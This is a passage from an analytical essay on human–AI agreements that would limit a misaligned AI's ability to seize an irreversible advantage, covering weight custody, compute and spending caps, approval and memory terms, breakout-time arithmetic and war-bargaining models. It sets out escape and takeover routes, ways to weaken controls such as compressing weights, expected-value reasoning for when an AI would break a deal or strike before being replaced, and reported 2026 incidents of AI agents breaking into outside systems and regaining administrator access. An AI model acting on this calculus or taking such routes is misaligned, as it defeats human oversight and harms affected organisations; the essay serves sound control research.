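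Memory doesn't explain the whole gap. Astra had notes in the standard harness too, so the comparison is between two kinds of memory. The adapter also handles context the way OpenAI trains its models to work, and a model trained to rely on written notes might have lost less. The results are also uneven. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2 percent in the standard harness, twice its score at low effort.

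The standard harness resembles a term that allows only readable storage, and Astra's notes show a weakness of that term. Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Someone who knows the game can work out that this is a sequence of moves, but an inspector with thousands of such notes probably couldn't. The agreement would therefore have to require ordinary language, and the AI would lose some of the precision that ARC Prize admired.

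OpenAI made a more direct test with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes on them, but had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the model's output to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in attributing the low score to the harness, and the test didn't separate the two settings' effects. But both runs used the same model and differed mostly in what it could remember.

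Two makers of agent software report even larger gains for Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30 percent alone. NVIDIA got 100 percent with a full agent system. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, got 99.95 percent with software that lets the model run commands, search and edit files, and manage its own context. Both systems add tools as well as memory, so neither result measures the effect of memory alone. Still, the Strands result raises the possibility that ordinary files, which people can open, could recover much of what Astra lost.

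Some of those files may be programs. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added modules for combat and for guards that move, and checked its predictions against what happened. A program like this stores what the AI has learned about the game, and a person can read and test it. It also makes the AI more capable in the next session, so it would fall under the ban on self-modification rather than the memory term.

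All these games are closed puzzles with fixed rules and are much shorter than the 200-hour project. The loss could be greater on longer work, because there is more to forget, or smaller, because people keep records of projects and can brief the AI again.

### A party that cannot remember its promises

Memory limits make any negotiated agreement with an AI harder, because an AI that forgets the negotiation cannot recall what either side promised. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris point out that this makes negotiating riskier for the AI than for the humans. The humans may learn that the AI is misaligned and remember it, while the AI "by default will forget about the negotiation". The paper proposes that the company promise to compensate the AI for this risk.

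They propose two main ways to inform later sessions. At the end of the talks, the AI can write a short summary of the outcome, which the company puts at the start of the AI's later prompts. Or the AI can write documents about the negotiation and its outcome, and the company can train the model on them. They think training is probably the best option in practice. The knowledge would then be in the weights and would survive even if every session and file were erased.

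Both remedies need an exception to the memory term. A summary that the AI could revise after each session would give it a place to store progress notes, so people should finalize the text when the agreement is signed. Training on documents about the deal changes the weights, but people carry out the training and can read the documents first. The paper acknowledges that, with either remedy, some AIs may still fail to convince themselves in another context that they really made the deal.

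People can erase the AI's working memory and still keep records that the AI isn't allowed to read. The paper suggests saving the AI's weights and its important conversations and actions, so that people can later use better tools to determine whether it kept its side of the agreement.

The AI has a harder problem, because the people who keep its records also decide which ones it sees. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that AIs have good reason to distrust what people tell them, since humans control much of their memory and input and routinely test them in invented situations. A company might truthfully tell one copy that another had accepted a deal on behalf of all of them. The copy being told wouldn't remember the deal, and the message would look the same in a test. Training doesn't remove the doubt, because developers can also train a model on false documents.

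The essay proposes three policies, which a company could combine:

- The company never deceives AIs about deals, and never tests them with fake offers that resemble real ones.
- It chooses a fixed phrase, an "honesty string", and tells an AI only the truth whenever that phrase is in the prompt. It removes the phrase from customers' messages so that they can't misuse it.
- It compensates an AI that helped people at its own expense, particularly if someone had deceived it.

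The honesty string best suits an AI without persistent memory, because the AI can learn the phrase in training and recognise it in any later session. The AI still has to trust the company to keep the rule. A cryptographic signature would be stronger, but the essay identifies no scheme that a language model could check without outside tools, which someone could tamper with.

Public commitments may help more. If a company announces its policy and people discuss it widely online, later models' training data will include those discussions. A company could easily forge a contract, but years of public discussion among strangers would be much harder to forge.

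There is a small precedent in an experiment where Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment. The essay credits the experimenters with keeping their main commitments. But the original prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trains its models, and Claude learned the full situation only when it asked for more information. The essay recommends that future offers state which commitments are binding and admit that other things the model has learned may be untrue.

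## How the terms compare and combine

The seven terms slow different steps and cause three kinds of delay. A proportional delay grows with the size of the job. For example, sending twice as much data takes twice as long. A fixed delay adds a set amount of time or work. A probable delay occurs only if a reviewer refuses or another instance raises the alarm, so a violator may lose no time.

| Term | Step it slows | Form of the delay | What erodes it | How easily people can see a breach | Main usefulness cost |
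|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human custody of the weights | Copying the model out | Proportional to the size of the weights | Smaller models, growing customer traffic | Easily for a large transfer, hardly for a slow hidden leak | Fewer customers or worse answers |
| Caps on compute and memory | Training a successor, running many copies | Proportional to the computing needed | More efficient algorithms | Easily in large data centres, hardly in clusters of 16 chips | Less service, less research |
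| Caps on capital | Renting chips, paying people | Proportional to the price | Cheaper computing, supporters who pay | Easily at the AI's own bank, hardly when supporters pay | Slow or impossible large purchases |
| Bans on self-modification | Gaining ability before the violation | Fixed amount of research left to do | Permitted research, discoveries the AI keeps to itself | Easily for a training run, hardly for an idea | Slower research, including safety research |
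| Human approval of external actions | Acting on the outside world | Fixed for each wait, probable for each refusal | Tired reviewers, unguarded connections | Easily if the AI asks, hardly if it gets round the approver | Reviewers' wages, waiting |
| Separation of duties | Getting other instances to join | Probable | Shared training, hidden channels | Easily if an honest instance can report it | More computing, less teamwork |
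| Limits on persistent memory | Continuing a plan in later sessions | Probable | Longer sessions | Hardly, since a one-line note may be enough | Worse results on long tasks |

Negotiators can calculate the delays from custody, compute caps and spending limits in advance, because each delay is a quantity divided by a rate. Memory limits seem to be the weakest of the seven terms, because they also hinder honest work and become less effective as sessions get longer.

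### A package with three routes

Suppose an AI system could reach an irreversible advantage by any of three routes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | Days at the start | Days with the copying delay doubled | Days with an approval rule instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights out | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| Working through people and institutions | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Acting from inside the developer's computers | 25 | 25 | 65 |
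| **Breakout interval** | **25** | **25** | **65** |

Suppose also that people need 44 days to respond: 30 to detect the violation, 7 to decide and 7 to act. With an interval of 25 days, the system would have its advantage five days before anyone noticed the violation. Doubling the copying delay wouldn't change this, and it might drive away half the developer's customers. The approval rule adds 40 days to the inside route and leaves people 21 days to spare. Stricter approval could add at most another 25 days to the interval, because working through people and institutions would then be the fastest route.

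Much of the 40-day delay from approval is only probable. If the rule delayed the violator by 40 days in four cases out of five and not at all in the fifth, the route would take 57 days on average. That is longer than a response time of 44 days, but one violation in five would still succeed before people could stop it. Adding a separation term with the same odds would reduce this to one in 25 if the two terms failed independently. They may not, because a disguise that fools a human reviewer may also fool the instance that checks the request. An agreement should therefore set its interval by the time an unusually lucky violator would need.

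### How the terms affect one another

Custody and compute caps reinforce each other, because an escaped copy needs both weights and chips. The copy can't run until the transfer is complete, so the time it needs to find hardware is added to the transfer time. But a violator can weaken both terms by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter of the trillion-parameter model in half a byte instead of one cuts the transfer from 100 days to 50 and the number of chips the copy needs from 13 to seven.

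Separation of duties also depends on memory limits. On 19 July 2026, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and forging software that earlier agents had left in a shared software cache. According to OpenAI, they used these to give themselves administrator access again. They did not need to talk to the earlier agents or repeat their work. Separating agents that run at the same time therefore achieves little if they can read what earlier agents left behind.

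Some terms can substitute for each other. At $2 an hour, a spending limit of $10,000 a day rents about 208 H100s, which would take about 140 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap of 208 rented chips gives the same 140 days, so having both adds nothing to this route, and negotiators could keep whichever term interferes less with the AI's legitimate work. If the agreement lowered the cap to 100 chips, the run would take 289 days and cost $4,800 a day, and negotiators could double the spending limit without shortening the run. The substitution works only for chips, because a cap on chips doesn't stop the AI from hiring people.

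Other terms interfere with each other. A memory limit needs an exception so that the AI can know what it agreed to, and a ban on holding money needs trustees so that people can pay the AI for keeping the agreement. A compute cap can also rule out separation of duties. Three different trillion-parameter models need 39 H100s, so a cap of 16 for the whole system leaves no room for independent checkers. The agreement would have to give the checkers their own chips that the system they check can't access.

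### Response times in 2026

The 44-day response time is invented, but three incidents in 2026 give an idea of a realistic figure. In each, an AI agent got into an outside organisation's computers without permission.

| | Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Earliest case (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access | 11 July | 19 June, Australian time | April, day not published |
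| Developer finds out | 20 July | by 12 August | 24 July |
| First notice to those affected | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July |
| Days until the developer finds out | 9 | at most 54 | 85 to 114 |
| Days until the notice | 9 | 83 | 88 to 117 |

Nine days after the attack began and seven days after it ended, OpenAI concluded that its models were probably behind it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* gives roughly ten days, citing the Wall Street Journal. The agents had reached the public internet on 8 July, twelve days before OpenAI reached that conclusion. OpenAI did not fully stop them until 29 July, 21 days after they first reached the internet, when it shut down the last remaining version of the main model's family.

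The decisive alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. They acted quickly, but in those five and a half hours the agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, took over an underlying server and created an administrator account. A response that takes hours may still be too slow when a system has already gained access.

The attack could also have ended much earlier. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules, but the decision to stop the tests for good came 55 days later. OpenAI has since said it will set thresholds for escalating such signals and specify who may pause the work. These changes could shorten that delay more than better alarms would.

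The Medicare incident shows delays at every stage. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and took another 29 days to email the agency responsible. The agency noticed the email after a day and a half and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach itself.

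Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* recounts that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, 84 days before the email. It was already 19 June in Australia, so the gap is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

Anthropic's earliest case may have gone unnoticed for longer still. Anthropic says only that its earliest incidents "date to April", so detection took between 85 and 114 days. Almost all of that time passed before the company began its review on 23 July. It stopped its cybersecurity tests that day and had found all three cases by the next. It could at first reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

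The time to detect depends heavily on whether someone is watching while the agents run. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors tests in real time, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. It isn't clear whether the 48 hours began with the intrusion or with the alarm.

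Governments can shorten the next stage by requiring prompt notice. Australia has accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026) but hasn't yet set a deadline.

In the worked package, the 65-day interval would have been long enough for a response like the one to the Hugging Face attack. With the Medicare timetable, people would have had at least 11 days left after detection, but only if OpenAI had acted at once instead of taking another 29 days to send an email. With Anthropic's timetable, the system would have had its advantage at least 20 days before anyone knew. None of these agents was trying to gain an irreversible advantage, and an agent that was might hide better. But most of the delays date from before developers had reason to look for such cases,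 so they may overstate how long detection would take now.

### Defining a pause by its breakout time

A proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026 would use breakout time to choose the level at which to pause AI development. Breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the permitted level to one thought to be dangerous. The permitted level would be set low enough for others to catch the team before it got there. Other proposals would freeze development at today's level or just below the dangerous one. The LessWrong proposal concerns states and companies, chiefly the United States and China, and doesn't treat an AI system as a party.

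It aims for a breakout time of at least two to three years, so that the true figure is at least one year. Its endpoint is an AI that can improve itself without human help, or one that can carry out biological attacks on people. Either would probably come before an irreversible advantage, the endpoint used for the seven terms, so the same number of years is a stricter target here. The author admits that one year is somewhat arbitrary, but defends it on the grounds that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. A year is about three times the longest delay in the 2026 incidents, which seems reasonable for a response that needs several governments to agree.

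Chips and permitted capability can be traded against each other. In the proposal's example, a pause that permits GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have roughly the same breakout time as one that permits an older model, Claude Fable 5, and twice as many chips. This works if halving the chips halves the speed of research, but a team with half the chips may keep more than half its speed because some research steps have to wait for others. A pause that permitted the stronger model in exchange for fewer chips would then have a shorter breakout time than its designers expected.

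The proposal also has trouble reaching its own target. Its author thinks current systems are one to two years from full self-improvement, and would therefore destroy the weights of at least the most capable ones, GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But developers could restart from the best models whose weights are already public, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. Adding that lag to the one to two years gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months at the present pace, so destroying weights might achieve two years but not three, and the rest would have to come from reducing the number of chips.

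Under the proposal, the governing body could change the thresholds in response to events. If someone leaked a method that made algorithms 20 percent more efficient, the body might order the most capable permitted model destroyed and fall back to an older one that this model had surpassed by 20 percent. If someone published a model above the limit, the body might reduce the number of chips anyone could hold.

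In an agreement with an AI, falling back in this way could mean destroying a system that had kept its side, and would break any promise to preserve its weights. Humans could instead move the weights to disconnected disks. Storage is easier to reverse than destruction, but that helps a violator as well as the custodians. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe 2022), published by the advocacy group JINSA, estimated that if a revived nuclear deal let Iran store its newer centrifuges, Iran could reinstall them in three weeks and have material for a bomb in about 26 weeks, half the year that the original deal was meant to guarantee. If Iran first completed its planned expansion, it would need about 19 weeks. JINSA opposed reviving the deal on those terms, but its reason for counting stored machines applies equally to chips and weights.

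### How much margin is enough?

The LessWrong post favors a breakout interval estimated at three years that turns out to be one year over an interval estimated at one year that turns out to be four months. Both estimates are three times the actual interval. If errors can be that large, the lower target of two years could leave only eight months, short of the one-year minimum. A two-year target is enough only if the estimate is at most twice the actual interval.

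The argument for a large margin depends on AI progress speeding up. In the earlier five-stage example, 11.3 months remained after stage 2, 5.9 after stage 3 and 2.4 after stage 4. If people think a system has just finished stage 2, their estimate is nearly twice the true interval if it has actually finished stage 3, and nearly five times if it has finished stage 4. A threefold margin would therefore cover a mistake of one stage but not two.

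A margin also wears away if nobody adjusts the thresholds. For a route whose length depends on a training run, a margin lasts

log(margin) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

years. With the range of estimates for algorithmic progress used for the compute caps, this gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A twofold margin lasts | A threefold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 12 months |
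| 6 times | 4.6 months | 7.4 months |
| 16 times | 3 months | 4.8 months |
| 60 times | 2 months | 3.2 months |

A pause that restricted research should slow these gains, so the bottom rows are probably too pessimistic. Even at the slowest rate, a yearly review would come just as a threefold margin ran out. Reviewing the thresholds every three months would allow a smaller margin, which would sacrifice less usefulness. The agreement would have to let the reviewers lower a threshold themselves, because a change that takes months to negotiate may come after the margin is gone.

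People can misjudge their own response time too. If the interval could be half the estimate and the response could take twice as long as planned, the estimated interval has to be four times the planned response time, or 176 days in the worked package. No multiple protects against a route nobody has listed. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through a service meant to supply them with software, and a margin calculated for other routes would not have slowed them. For unlisted routes, break-out tests are a better use of effort than a larger margin.

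### Finding the package that costs least

Negotiators can start from the interval they need and work backwards. They list the routes that are shorter, find the cheapest terms that lengthen each one enough, and count a term only once if it slows several routes. Terms that lengthen only routes that are already long enough can go. In the worked package, suppose these further terms are available, again with invented numbers:

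| Term | Days added to working through people | Days added to acting from inside | Legitimate work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | 45 | 0 | 3% |
| Approval of irreversible actions | 0 | 40 | 4% |
| Separation of duties | 0 | 30 | 5% |
| Approval of every action | 30 | 80 | 20% |

If delays and losses simply add up, the cheapest packages for a response time of 44 days are:

| Margin over the response time | Interval needed | Cheapest package | Interval achieved | Legitimate work lost |
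|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | more than 44 days | Approval of irreversible actions | 65 days | 4% |
| Half as much again | 66 days | The same, with separation of duties | 90 days | 9% |
| Three times | 132 days | Approval of every action, separation of duties and a spending limit | 135 days | 28% |

Lost work rises in jumps as the required interval grows. Raising the requirement from 65 days to 66 more than doubles the lost work, because the term that loses the least work falls one day short and negotiators must add a second. The two terms together give an interval of 90 days, which is more than required. With estimates this uncertain, losing that much more work to meet a requirement one day longer would make little sense, and negotiators would do better to check the estimate or slightly tighten the first term.

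They can also recover some usefulness by loosening the limits on routes that are longer than necessary. Suppose copying the weights out takes 180 days, of which 120 are transfer time, and the required interval is 66 days. The developer could double the permitted outflow and so send its customers twice as much text. This would shorten the route to 120 days and leave the interval unchanged.

Faster detection may sacrifice less work than any of the terms. If monitoring cut detection from 30 days to two, people would need 16 days to detect and respond instead of 44. A threefold margin would require a breakout interval of 48 days, which approval of irreversible actions alone would provide. The lost work would fall from 28 percent to 4, not counting the cost of monitoring. This depends on the monitoring working against a system that tries to evade it, which the New South Wales case doesn't establish.

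The best package also depends on the system's job. Limits of 10 GB of outflow a day and 16 chips hardly hinder an assistant that serves 300 researchers, and custody can delay copying by 100 days. A public chatbot takes few external actions that need approval, but its answers need so much outflow that, even with compressed text, a copy could be transferred out in only ten to twenty days. If an escaped copy could quickly find chips and money, copying would be the chatbot's fastest route to breakout, and approval requirements would not lengthen the interval. Its developer would have to serve fewer people, send shorter answers or detect the transfer within days.

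## Whether strict terms make an early violation more attractive

A term can lengthen the breakout interval and still increase the danger, if it gives the AI a reason to break an agreement that it would otherwise have kept. An AI that weighs its options complies if

value of compliance ≥ (chance of success × value of success) + (chance of failure × value of being caught).

A violation succeeds if the AI gains an irreversible advantage before humans can respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to the AI and that being caught, which leads to shutdown, is worth 0. If compliance is worth 10 and the chance of success is 0.08, a violation has an expected value of 8, so the AI complies. Negotiators then add terms that cut the chance of success to 0.05 but also take away so much money and computing time that compliance is worth only 4. A violation now has an expected value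 of 5, so the AI attempts one. The stricter terms have raised the chance of a successful violation from 0 to 5 percent.

If being caught is worth 0 to the AI, it complies when the value of compliance divided by the chance that a violation succeeds is at least 100. The stricter terms lowered this ratio from 125 to 80, so the AI no longer complies. It would have kept complying if the terms had cut the chance of success to 0.04. Negotiators should therefore prefer terms that reduce the chance of success proportionally more than the value of compliance.

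Humans can also raise the value of compliance by offering the AI a benefit, but this helps less if a violator gets the benefit too. Suppose a promise to preserve the AI's weights is worth 5 to it. If humans keep the promise whatever the AI does, compliance is worth 15 and a violation 12.6, so the gap between them grows only from 2 to 2.4. If humans keep it only for an AI that complies, the gap grows to 7.

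### When one side expects to grow weaker

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys a fifth of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both would do better by splitting them equally.

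In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that one reason states fight is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep today's bargain once it has the power to demand more. Its rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning, even if both sides understand each other's aims perfectly. In Fearon's account, the declining state mainly fears the peace it would have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing army, and Fearon thinks it made them readier to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself.

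In his model, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning a war now and later, c is what war would cost the declining state, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period compared with this one. Take δ as 0.9 and c as half of what the two sides have to divide in each period. If the rival's chance is about to rise from 70 to 80 percent, the left side is 0.02 and the right side 0.005, so the declining state attacks. If the chance will rise only to 75 percent, the left side is negative and the state accepts the peace.

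An individual AI model is often the declining party, because its developer plans to replace it or tighten its terms. The next table extends the opening example to two periods. Compliance in the first period is worth 1, and a violation in that period has a 0.08 chance of success. The AI's best option is in bold.

| Second period | Value of complying then | Chance of success then | Violate now | Comply in both periods | Comply now, violate later |
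|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same terms | 9 | 0.08 | 8 | **10** | 9 |
| Tighter terms | 3 | 0.02 | **8** | 4 | 3 |
| Looser or expired terms | 12 | 0.20 | 8 | 13 | **21** |
| The AI is replaced | 0 | 0 | **8** | 1 | 1 |

A plan to tighten the terms can provoke the AI to violate them before the change takes effect. A plan to loosen them gives it a reason to wait, but the AI may then commit a violation that is more likely to succeed. An expiry date has the same effect as a plan to loosen the terms if the AI will still be running after the limits expire.

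To keep the AI compliant under the tighter terms, humans would have to make the second period worth at least 7 instead of 3. They could promise this, but by the second period they would be in a stronger position and could break the promise. Payment in advance, or into a trust that they can't cancel, would be more convincing. Fearon similarly notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength, because doing so can prevent an attack.

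The speed of the change also matters. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that several kinds of commitment problem lead to war through large, rapid shifts in power. In one simple version, with very patient states, war follows if

shift in the chance of winning × share of resources that survives a war > share that a war destroys.

If war destroys 20 percent, a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause a war. Three shifts of 10 points need not cause one, because after each shift the stronger side can still offer the weaker side a bargain it prefers to fighting. This favours tightening an AI agreement in small steps and giving the AI something at each step. Small steps without compensation would not help much, since an AI that can see the whole schedule will judge the steps together.

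Powell also describes territory, such as a mountain pass, where a small concession brings a large military gain. A working copy of the weights outside human custody would be a concession of this kind. Negotiators can't grant such a copy in small steps, as they can with a higher spending limit.

The prediction that a rising party will wait has exceptions. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that some weak but rising states went to war, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Humans therefore can't assume an AI will wait just because its position is improving.

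### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein describe relations between humans and a misaligned AI under present law as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can "attack" or "ignore" the other, and each does best by attacking, although both would be better off if neither did. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals.

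| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same holds for humans, so both attack and get a total of 2,000 instead of the 6,000 they would get by ignoring each other. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs.

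The threat of penalties doesn't deter the AI, because it already expects its developer to replace it with a better-behaved model. In the compliance inequality, complying is then worth no more to the AI than being caught, so any chance of success makes a violation worthwhile.

A guarantee against deletion might make the AI obey, but Salib and Goldstein find this solution fragile. Suppose humans keep exploiting the AI's work but protect it enough to raise its payoff from 0 to 1,500, leaving humans with 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer works, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and that would leave humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it.

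Humans may also expect AI to overtake them, which would give them a reason to disable it while they can. An AI that knows this will trust their guarantees less. Both sides can see themselves as declining at the same time, because a particular model may expect to be replaced while humans expect AI as a whole to grow stronger.

The argument, like Salib and Goldstein's case for property rights, applies only to moderately powerful AIs. It also depends on the payoffs. If long-term trade makes peace valuable enough, peace and mutual attack are both stable, and each side has to believe that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights could signal that humans will do so. Fearon doubted that two states would have much trouble coordinating in such a game, since they can talk to each other. However, an AI has more reason than a state to suspect that the talk is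 a test.

### Why an early AI might accept a deal

A misaligned AI that is too weak to win has less to lose from a bargain. In Redwood Research's paper on early schemers, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris argue that such a system has few good alternatives, because it probably can't take over and more capable models will soon replace it. To influence the future, it needs a successor that gains power and acts on its predecessor's goals.

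A successor could serve the AI's interests if it has similar goals by default, rewards earlier models that helped it, or was secretly trained by the AI to share its goals. The paper considers all three unreliable. The successor does not yet exist, so the AI can't negotiate with it. If the developer failed to align the AI, the AI may do no better at aligning its successor, particularly if it has to work in secret. Developers can also make matching goals less likely by changing the training data between generations.

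With a 1 percent chance of success, a violation in the opening example is worth 1 to the AI. If the AI thinks there is a 20 percent chance that humans will deliver a promised reward, it should accept any reward worth more than 5. But if it also thinks a later model has a 30 percent chance of taking over and a 10 percent chance of sharing its goals, waiting for that model is worth 3, so the reward has to exceed 15.

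Several things besides the AI's distrust can block a deal. AI may progress so fast that little time separates models that humans can control without paying them from models that no longer need to bargain. A company can't commit its government or future generations to a payment. People may refuse to support what the AI wants. Even if both sides would gain, a promise not to attempt a takeover is hard to check. Evidence of past sabotage is easier to check, so humans could start by buying that evidence and paying promptly.

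Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes further obstacles. If an AI confesses, its developer may modify it or withhold it from use. Paying for evidence could even encourage a model to scheme and save the proof to sell later.

The limited experimental evidence doesn't settle what an AI would accept as payment. Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objection to Fish. A way to object may therefore make compliance more attractive to an AI at almost no cost, though one experiment with an old model is weak support for this.

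### What Iran did when compliance lost its value

Iran's conduct after 2018 is a partial test of the inequality. The United States left the nuclear deal that year and restored its sanctions, so Iran still bore the burdens of compliance but lost much of the benefit. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in May 2019. By June 2020 it was enriching uranium to 4.5 percent, above the limit of 3.67 percent, and running more than 6,100 first-generation centrifuges, above the limit of 5,060. It held 1,088 kilograms of enriched uranium. Estimates of its breakout time had fallen from about a year to between three and six months, according to the Arms Control Association.

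Iran announced these steps instead of rushing for a bomb, and said it would reverse them if it got sanctions relief. In 2020 the US State Department judged that Iran had not decided to build a weapon. The inequality correctly predicts that Iran would stop complying fully, but it leaves out the option Iran chose, a limited and reversible violation meant to restore the bargain. Iran may also have held back because it expected a rush for a bomb to fail.

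Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, in 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The side that feared the other's growing capability struck first, much as Fearon's model would predict. Humans might react the same way to an AI that exceeded its limits step by step, even if the AI only wanted better terms.

An AI would probably find Iran's strategy harder to copy, because a model that expects to be replaced within months can't wait years for a better offer, as Iran could. A developer would also probably shut down an AI that announced a violation in advance. An agreement could give the AI a safer way to complain, for example by letting it refuse certain tasks or ask an outside panel to review a term if humans have not kept their commitments.

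### Should the terms ignore what the AI wants?

One could object that the breakout interval is useful because it doesn't depend on an AI's goals, which nobody can reliably observe. Negotiators can estimate how long a transfer or a training run takes, but they can only guess the values in the inequality. On this view, they should leave the AI's preferences out of the analysis.

But the terms affect the AI's choice whether or not anyone can measure its preferences. Suppose some systems reason as in the opening example, while others would attack at any odds. The looser terms give an attacker an 8 percent chance of success, but only the second kind attacks, while the stricter terms reduce the chance to 5 percent, but both kinds attack. The looser terms are safer if fewer than 62.5 percent of systems would attack at any odds, though someone who considers capacity alone would always choose the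 stricter ones.

The objection is more convincing if terms can make success almost impossible. If an attack has a 0.001 chance of success, the AI complies even when compliance is worth only 0.2, and if it did attack, it would almost certainly fail. The danger is greatest when terms are strict enough to make compliance unattractive but not to rule out success. Terms that rule out success may prevent too much useful work, as the package with a threefold margin suggested.

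Negotiators can consider both capacity and incentives without knowing much about the AI's goals. They can first find the packages that give people enough time to respond, then choose the one that leaves the AI the most to gain by complying. The Arms Control Association similarly recommends combining limits on Iran's programme with measures that affect its decisions. It cites James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, who testified in 2012 that Iran weighed benefits and drawbacks and that other countries could therefore influence it.

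### Keeping the terms provisional

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a similar question about deals between states and between individuals. Some deals are possible only while neither side knows who will win. In its example, two powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If both value each tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth as much to them as a certain 100 units, so an even split that guarantees each 5,000 is far better. As one side becomes more confident of winning, the joint gain from a deal shrinks. Both sides would accept an even split only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent.

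This is a reason to reach an agreement early, but an early agreement may also commit people to terms they later regret if, for example, they learn that a model is far more capable than they thought or that its welfare matters morally. Forethought suggests, as one solution, more modest deals that expire or cover only limited resources. It also warns that a side confident it can take everything has a strong reason to defect, and that a balance in which neither side can win with one move may be fragile.

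A single expiry date in a human–AI agreement would create the sudden change that is dangerous in Powell's model. The parties could instead review the limits regularly and adjust them in small steps as algorithms and monitoring improve. The agreement should also specify in advance what evidence would justify a change, so that the AI has less reason to treat each review as the start of its own removal.

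The promises made to the AI must be harder to revoke than the limits placed on it. If humans can cancel its payment or the preservation of its weights at any review, those promises make compliance little more valuable to the AI. People must therefore keep these commitments small enough to honour even if they later change their minds about the AI. Salib and Goldstein would accept more risk, since they think it is generally safer to grant AIs rights too early than too late.
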